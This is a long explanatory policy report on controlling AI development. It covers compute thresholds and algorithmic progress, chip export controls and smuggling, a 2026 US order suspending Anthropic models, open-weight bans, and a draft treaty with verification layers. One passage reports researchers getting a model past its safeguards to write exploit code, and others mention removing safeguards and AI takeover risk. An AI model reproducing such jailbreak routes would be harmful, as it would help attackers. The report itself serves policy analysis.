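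Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller clusters. Barnett also suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic from such a run, although a skilled adversary might disguise it. Each added measure would require governments to supervise more ordinary computer owners. They would probably not have to supervise home computers, because *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers training across large numbers of them unlikely ever to be feasible.

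### How quickly a threshold loses its effect

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data that reduce the training compute needed for a given capability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years it is the original amount divided by *r* to the power *t*.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations today and governments ban training above 10²⁴. The table shows how long the ban would keep the capability out of reach at different rates of progress, if nobody lowered the threshold.

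| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10²² | 1 year |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10 months |
| 60-fold | about 5 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At the threefold rate, in three years someone who wanted the capability would need about 350 of these chips for a month. At the sixtyfold rate, they would need only one chip for a day or two, and no government could enforce a threshold that low.

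The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The study fitted statistical models to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than more compute. It covered only pre-training, so it left out gains from post-training, which have mattered a great deal since. The estimate also falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time.

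The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Barnett's colleague Scher (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher measured how fast the lowest training compute used to reach each level of ability fell, with ability scored on an index of ten benchmarks. The average decline was about 60-fold a year when he gave more weight to the levels he trusted most, and the median was 16-fold.

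Scher's results for single levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, because each rests on a handful of models. A critic commenting on his post took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. When Scher removed two models the critic suspected of distorting the result, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher does not believe the headline number himself. He estimates 20-fold for the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

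Scher measured how quickly others catch up with a capability that already exists. Later developers can distill the first model or copy its methods, and they know it can be done. If a ban prevented the first model from being built, they would have no model to learn from, so his figure probably overstates how fast a threshold would erode while the ban held. It is a better guide to what happens after one developer has reached the capability.

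Other estimates fall between these two or below them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated sixfold a year, with a range from no progress to 50-fold. Ho later reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), called it shoddy, and guessed about tenfold once post-training is included. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found about 1.6-fold when the amount of data and model size stay the same.

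There is also reason to doubt that better methods can shrink a large training run to a very small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known improvements from small models, singly or in combination, to measure how much computing power they had saved. At that scale, they could account for a less than 100-fold gain in efficiency, while Epoch AI's earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as the training run grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

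If they are right, a method that saves a large laboratory a lot may save a small group very little, and the sixtyfold row in the table is very unlikely to hold for three years. But their experiments used tiny models, so they had to extrapolate by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the scale of 2023. They also did not test gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the recent progress.

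*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* responds to the problem of erosion by arguing that better methods help everyone, so the developers with the most compute will probably stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences against whatever others can do. Governments would then need to control only the most advanced capabilities at any given time and could let older ones spread. This suits a policy of pacing, but it is less useful if, as Barnett fears, a single dangerous model could be catastrophic whoever builds it.

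### The case against controlling compute

Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to control. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments like compute thresholds because they fit the existing export control system of licences, shipments and inspections, and that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. How a model was trained does not show who uses it or for what. Gomes adds that the changes that do most to make a model dangerous, such as removing its safeguards, take so little compute that no threshold would catch them.

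Gomes also thinks restrictions can move risk instead of reducing it. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with GPUs, and for most of the others, a downloaded model is the most practical way to have AI under their own control. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to smugglers, foreign providers and unapproved tools, which nobody supervises. He would let weights circulate widely but build checks into the chips that run them.

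These objections are strong against the idea that a compute threshold can prevent misuse of existing models. They are weaker against using chip controls to slow development of the next frontier model, since developers still need very large clusters to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the leading developers have been using more compute even as their methods improved.

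### How chip controls have worked in practice

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the longest test of whether limiting access to chips can control AI development. Chinese companies have got around them by smuggling chips and by renting chips located abroad.

In September 2026, American prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with sending more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia chips to China, using paperwork that named customers in Malaysia and Singapore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the packing list for one shipment showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, and a partner of Lui's soon reported that all 27 had gone on to China.

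In a larger case, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and others allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok and shipped them to China instead. To fool inspectors, they allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on dummy machines. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, says officials now believe that China has smuggled in more than 115,000 restricted chips. That would be enough to train a frontier model by Barnett's figures if one developer had them all in one place, but they are probably spread among many buyers.

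These cases show that chipmakers can count the chips they sell without knowing where those chips end up. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company had far too little data-centre space for its servers. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth in a friendly country are no cause for suspicion. Barnett proposes that new chips should work only if their location can be verified, but this would not affect chips already sold.

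American policy has also loosened at times. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, stopped refusing by default to license sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began deciding case by case.

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in other countries, which was easier than smuggling them and appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

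A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that work as one are counted together towards this limit. An operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and operators that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

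The limit is low compared with a frontier cluster but not negligible. At the H100 speed used above, 750 chips could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in about four months. A company could also try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, but it would then face the same difficulties as distributed training.

A court may strike down the rule. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. It had also backed a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing law allows everything in the rule.

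Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. The same person said capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

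This is a forecast from an unnamed source, and it assumes a complete cut-off. Licences may still be granted under the rule, and Moonshot may find other suppliers. Better methods can also make up for some of the missing chips. In November Z.ai, whose larger flagship was running late, released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models three or four times that size. Still, an extra six months between releases would be a large delay, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only several months.

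Chip controls have also had side effects. A shortage of chips makes it hard for companies to serve many customers, and Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that this is one reason Chinese developers publish their weights, since companies elsewhere can then host the models. If so, the controls have encouraged the spread of finished Chinese models while slowing the training of new ones.

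US restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that he expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but that Chinese developers could become less vulnerable to the restrictions over time. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether these systems can stay reliable through a long training run. If they can, Chinese developers will have a supply of chips that does not depend on American licences.

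## How far does one country's law reach?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

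Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep some control by preferring choices they could later reverse, since they would probably be wrong about something. Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse. With most technologies, changing course gets harder over years, but with open weights much of that difficulty arrives on the day of publication. Governments have longer to act on a closed model, as the United States did in June 2026, because its provider can still change or withdraw it.

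### The American orders of June 2026

Semafor reports that the Trump administration initially had little interest in regulating AI and removed earlier rules on safety reviews. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). He had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. The final order required no licence or clearance, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

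The government's assessments under this order are classified. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order does not define which models it covers and that developers will receive their results only "as appropriate", so a company has little basis for contesting a decision.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable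 way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the work with other models and that all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit.

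Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and the government has not published its letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that nearly everything known about the order is second-hand. According to one single-source report, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

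A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners from the controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, although it also flags more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government more early access to future models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in July, according to National Law Review.

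While Fable was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". The review system promised on 2 June did not yet exist. Companies were also unsure who was in charge, because the request to OpenAI had come from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department.

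Chinese developers kept releasing models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. On 16 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. National Law Review reports that K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major ranking of coding ability, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### What the government could and could not stop

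The US government needed only one unpublished letter to get two of the world's most capable models switched off in an evening, without a vote in Congress or a court hearing. This worked because the developer was an American company, held the weights on servers it controlled, and obeyed at once. The government also got lasting changes, including a better classifier and a closer look at future models.

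But the order did little to keep the capability from anyone. If Anthropic's tests are right, people could have got the same exploit from Kimi K2.7 throughout the three weeks. American officials had no comparable way to halt GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, whose developers are in Beijing.

Whether the June order made sense depends on what a government is trying to restrict. Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist, distinguishes two approaches. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials restrict a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do. The order fails this test if Kimi K2.7 could do the same work. Under the capability-based approach, officials restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if similar models are available, so the order looks reasonable.

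Hoefer takes the capability-based approach seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. The approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But almost every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so the approach could justify controls on nearly all of them. In practice, it would restrict closed American models most, because the government can reach them.

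The order also did diplomatic damage. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could turn off the switch "from one day to the next", it would hurt American AI companies and the economies that depend on them. Countries that want to avoid this risk have few alternatives. National Law Review reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that many national AI projects build on American or Chinese open models. For example, the United Arab Emirates based its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. Every sudden shutdown of an American model gives such countries another reason to prefer open models, whose weights they can keep, and many of the best open models are Chinese.

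Critics who accept that the government should be able to recall a dangerous model objected to how it did so. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and open process.

### Why export law stops at publication

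American export law covers software and technical data as well as goods, but it generally does not cover information that is already public. The June letter could restrict access to Mythos because Anthropic had kept the model private. If the weights had been on a public website, a license requirement could not have restricted access to them.

The United States once wrote export controls for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation, required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models abroad, and officials would normally refuse one outside a short list of allied countries. The rule even covered weights trained in other countries if the data centre used American chips. But it exempted open-weight models because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in Gomes). A developer that needed a licence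 to send its weights to one foreign customer could therefore publish them to the whole world without one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but never formally repealed it. The text was still in the federal regulations as of July 2026, and National Law Review argues that the Commerce Department could resume enforcing the controls on closed weights without notice.

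Governments have lost this kind of fight before. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required the State Department's permission. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the department refused him permission to share either the code or the paper describing it. He sued, and a district court held that both were speech. The court therefore found the licence requirement to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it made him get the government's permission before he could speak.

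A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the full appeals court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the court ruled. The case therefore never produced a final judgment on whether code is speech, although people often cite it as if it had.

By then, publication had made most of the controls ineffective. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached the internet in 1991 and quickly spread abroad. The controls did not apply to printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies also sold their own encryption, so the rules cost American firms sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone who badly wanted it.

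Encryption is a good comparison for AI models that are already public, because people can copy them just as freely. The comparison is weaker for unreleased models, because a frontier model takes a huge cluster to train, while a competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics and run it on a home computer. A government that acts before a model is released has only a few companies to deal with, an advantage that the officials who tried to control encryption never had.

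### Are model weights speech?

If Congress required a licence to publish weights, a developer would probably challenge it under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and nobody knows who would win. Unlike source code, which programmers write and can read, weights are billions of numbers produced by a training run, and no person wrote them or can read them as a text. The Lawfare article on Bernstein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights.

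Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to First Amendment protection because they are models of human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which upholds a law only if it serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than it must. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes a related idea, that a model's answers are somebody's speech. A chatbot may name a favourite Beatle that its user and everyone at the company that built it would reject, so it is hard to say which human is speaking. But the essay accepts that some laws on model weights could be unconstitutional.

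US courts can restrict the publication of code even when they treat it as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code was speech but still upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people break into computers. The cases are therefore less favourable to publishers than Gomes suggests in writing that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech and that limits on publishing it face strict scrutiny.

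Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unsettled whether the First Amendment requires them. When American governments have required licences for speech, as film censors did, the Supreme Court has insisted on quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. A licensing law that offered both would be more likely to survive a court challenge than controls the government imposes by private letter.

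### How the European Union treats open models

The European Union's AI Act applies directly to open models. It covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing the technical documentation it otherwise requires, if the licence lets people use, modify and share the model and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. These developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

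The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, normally those above the Act's 10²⁵ threshold. Their developers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights, including testing whether the model can be made to misbehave and keeping it secure. In 2026, by contrast, the US government apparently left open-weight models out of its voluntary review after a campaign led by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The review therefore omits the models that can't be recalled after release.

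The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a closed model, such an order would work much as the June letter did, but a recall would not reach other people's copies of an open-weight model. The Act therefore influences open models mainly before publication, and that influence depends on the developer caring about the European market.

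Another gap concerns people who modify existing models. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does this and republishes the model would usually have no such duties, although other laws may apply to what they or their users do with it.

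Özcan and colleagues compared the rules in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no shared standard for when developers should publish an advanced model. They propose a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly if the model does better in a rigorous risk assessment.

### Could a government ban open-weight models?

Many people think such a ban would be unenforceable. The reporter Tony Peng has argued that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, because people share published weights around the world within minutes.

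MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disagrees. He opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but would ban any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. He points out that people usually get models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can bind all of these companies. A ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary businesses would not go. Governments also keep their bans on guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break them.

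He is right that a ban can be useful without stopping everyone. How useful it is depends on who is likely to do harm. If the main danger is a large number of casual users, making a model hard to find and host would reduce that danger a lot. But a skilled criminal group needs only one copy, which it can get from a foreign website and run on a foreign server. Hosts would also need a way to recognise a banned model after someone has altered and renamed it. Smaller models need no host, so a ban on them would depend on searching people's computers.

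MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers and companies are the real gap in enforcement. He proposes that the United States make safety testing a condition of access to its market for both foreign and domestic models, and seek China's cooperation on the narrow dangers both countries fear.

### American companies and Chinese models

A ban on using Chinese open-weight models would affect a lot of ordinary business. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

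*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports the committees' finding that in August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. The committees think OpenRouter's data may greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because it doesn't include models that companies run on their own machines. The data may also overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, because it leaves out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

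The committees compare these models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congressional investigators warned about that equipment in 2012, but rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. This illustrates the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used. The committees think models will be harder to remove than the equipment because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and built into other products without any sign of its origin.

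According to Yeni Şafak, they did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive information because of a Chinese model. Uren finds their account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system could have hidden flaws. DoorDash told them that it treats all output from its models as untrusted. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers.

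Officials, members of Congress and outside experts have suggested several ways to limit the use of these models, and few are in force.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep DeepSeek's models out of civilian agencies' systems | Federal agencies | In force |
| Keep all Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work | Agencies and their contractors | House committees recommend it |
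| Remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | Infrastructure operators | House committees recommend it |
| Disclose the use of Chinese models on company websites | Companies such as Airbnb | Officials have discussed it |
| Impose sanctions on Chinese developers | The developers and companies that deal with them | Officials have considered it |
| Ban models that fail a safety assessment | Developers, hosts and cloud companies | MacCarthy proposes it |

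The purchasing rules are the easiest to defend in court because they limit what the government buys, not what people may publish. Kyle Chan of Brookings warned that an outright ban on Chinese models could violate the First Amendment, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought it would be more workable to discourage government suppliers from using the models and to publish findings about the models' risks.

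Disclosure would put pressure on companies without forbidding anything. A Reuters report in the Hindustan Times describes the plan as a "name and shame" campaign and says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. One of the government's own websites had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Public attention may already have had some effect. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to replace competing models.

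Measures aimed at the developers themselves look weaker. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that the department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to it, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models. But Z.ai, which the committees call by its older name, Zhipu, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its models.

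Rules for American companies also protect mainly those companies and their customers, and do little to stop attackers. The committees cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No rule about which models a bank may buy would have kept the attacker from using that tool.

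The same problem affects the recommendation that Uren likes best, a national programme to build American open-weight models with public computing power and lawful access to the outputs of leading closed models. The programme could make businesses less dependent on China. But nobody could recall those models either, and if they were as good at hacking as the Chinese ones, they would be as useful to criminals.

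### What a ban would cost

The strongest objection to a ban is that it would leave everyone dependent on a few closed providers. In an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), technology companies concede that nobody can control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban because businesses do not want to be tied to one supplier and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dependence on suppliers was no longer a hypothetical worry after June 2026. *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, in the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, argues that open weights keep one government from switching off another country's AI overnight. The House committees partly agree, and acknowledged in July that American companies want alternatives to a small number of closed models.

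A ban on open-weight models could make lawful security work harder. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A security engineer whose legitimate request is blocked can turn to an open-weight model today. Under a ban, that engineer would need special permission from a closed provider, while an attacker could still use an illegal copy.

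Brookings adds that bans invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate, and compares them to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. Many companies that oppose a ban have a financial stake. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips if many small developers need them. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, favours chip controls and mandatory testing, which would help companies that already have plenty of computing power.

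A ban limited to dangerous models would avoid many of these drawbacks, at least at first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But the best open-weight models may not stay free of those capabilities for long. According to the House committees, an American developer judged in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. A safety test that Mythos Preview would fail might therefore already rule out the most capable open-weight models.

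In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that open-weight AI probably can't last, but he would rather wait for this to become obvious than spend political effort on a ban now. He thinks open models would pose a limited risk of AI takeover if the leading closed models were safe and stayed about six months ahead. That is a reasonable judgment about takeover, but it applies less to hacking, where an attacker can do damage with a six-month-old model. Waiting also makes a later ban harder, as Collingridge described, because more businesses come to rely on these models every month.

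China's government could do more to control Chinese open weights than any American law can, because it has authority over the companies before they release the weights. The House committees and Outlook India both report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If it imposed those restrictions, American companies would lose future versions of the models they now build on, but they would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

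## Could states restrain AI development together?

A government that stops its own companies from building a dangerous model may lose a technological lead and still face the same danger from abroad. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely from the research institute RAND, gives the example of AI systems that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one state secures its systems, terrorists can turn to another state's.

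This fear has already affected domestic rules. In the US Congress, lobbyists appear to have defeated a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would let China take the lead from America. China's government has also backed away from stricter proposals, amid arguments there that falling behind is the greater danger. Countries have sometimes given up a weapon without waiting for their rivals, as the United States did with biological weapons, but this is harder when leaders expect a technology to determine which countries are richer and stronger.

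A pause by one country would also be short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Six months might be enough to test a model or repair vulnerable software. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, so they think it has to cover the whole world.

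### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal so far is a treaty of fifteen articles that Barnett helped write. It is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

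Any cluster more powerful than those sixteen chips would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing. If the inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The treaty accepts that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public. It would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, which would prevent large improvements but not the removal of safeguards.

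The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would soon make any fixed limit useless. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but specialised work such as medical diagnosis could continue.

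To check this, American and Chinese officials would track and interview researchers, as Barnett also proposes, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

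An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and each member would have a veto. A country that suspected another of cheating could request a short-notice inspection. If the council approved, the suspected country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The council could respond to a violation with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips or calls for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

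The veto is a serious weakness. The council must be unanimous to order an inspection, so China or the United States could block any inspection of its own sites. The treaty partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and having each power run its own intelligence effort. But if either power caught the other cheating and could not persuade it to stop, it could only impose its own sanctions or attack a nuclear-armed state.

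Scher and colleagues expect leaders to comply because superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. A leader who believed their own country could control it would have much less reason to comply.

Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers and concentrating chips could help authoritarian governments. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and perhaps only one to ten people would be in charge of it. This argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence could come fairly soon. For anyone else, the harm from surveillance is certain and the benefit is speculative. Scher and colleagues also say that no government yet has the will to sign such a treaty, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and shared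 standards for testing models.

### How could inspectors check what a data centre is doing?

Any agreement, whether it bans training or only requires safety tests, depends on verification. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the owner of the chips really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs?
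- Are there any hidden data centres?

A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is about as good as its weakest check.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with certain code and data. Inspectors could repeat random stretches of the training run on computers they trust. If they got roughly the same results, the company probably did what it said. They could then run safety tests on the model. Power meters could show whether the company's data centre used more electricity than the declared work needed. To look for hidden data centres, inspectors could trace a random sample of chips from the factory to the scrapyard.

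Baker and colleagues group such methods into six layers. Each could in principle answer all four questions by itself, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data behind each result | Chips that makers and owners cannot secretly alter |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Software to interpret the traffic and, for the best version, redesigned hardware |
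| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the owner declared | Suitable sensors, trusted computers and tests that catch faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Protection for staff and safe ways to report |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a cover story | Agreement on what inspectors may ask |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | No new technology |

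The three technical layers depend on tools that nobody has fully built or tested against a determined state. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features, but these features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot fix such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

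Owners could add taps and sensors to existing chips, but precise monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions of devices in total. Sensors also have a margin of error, so a small project could go undetected.

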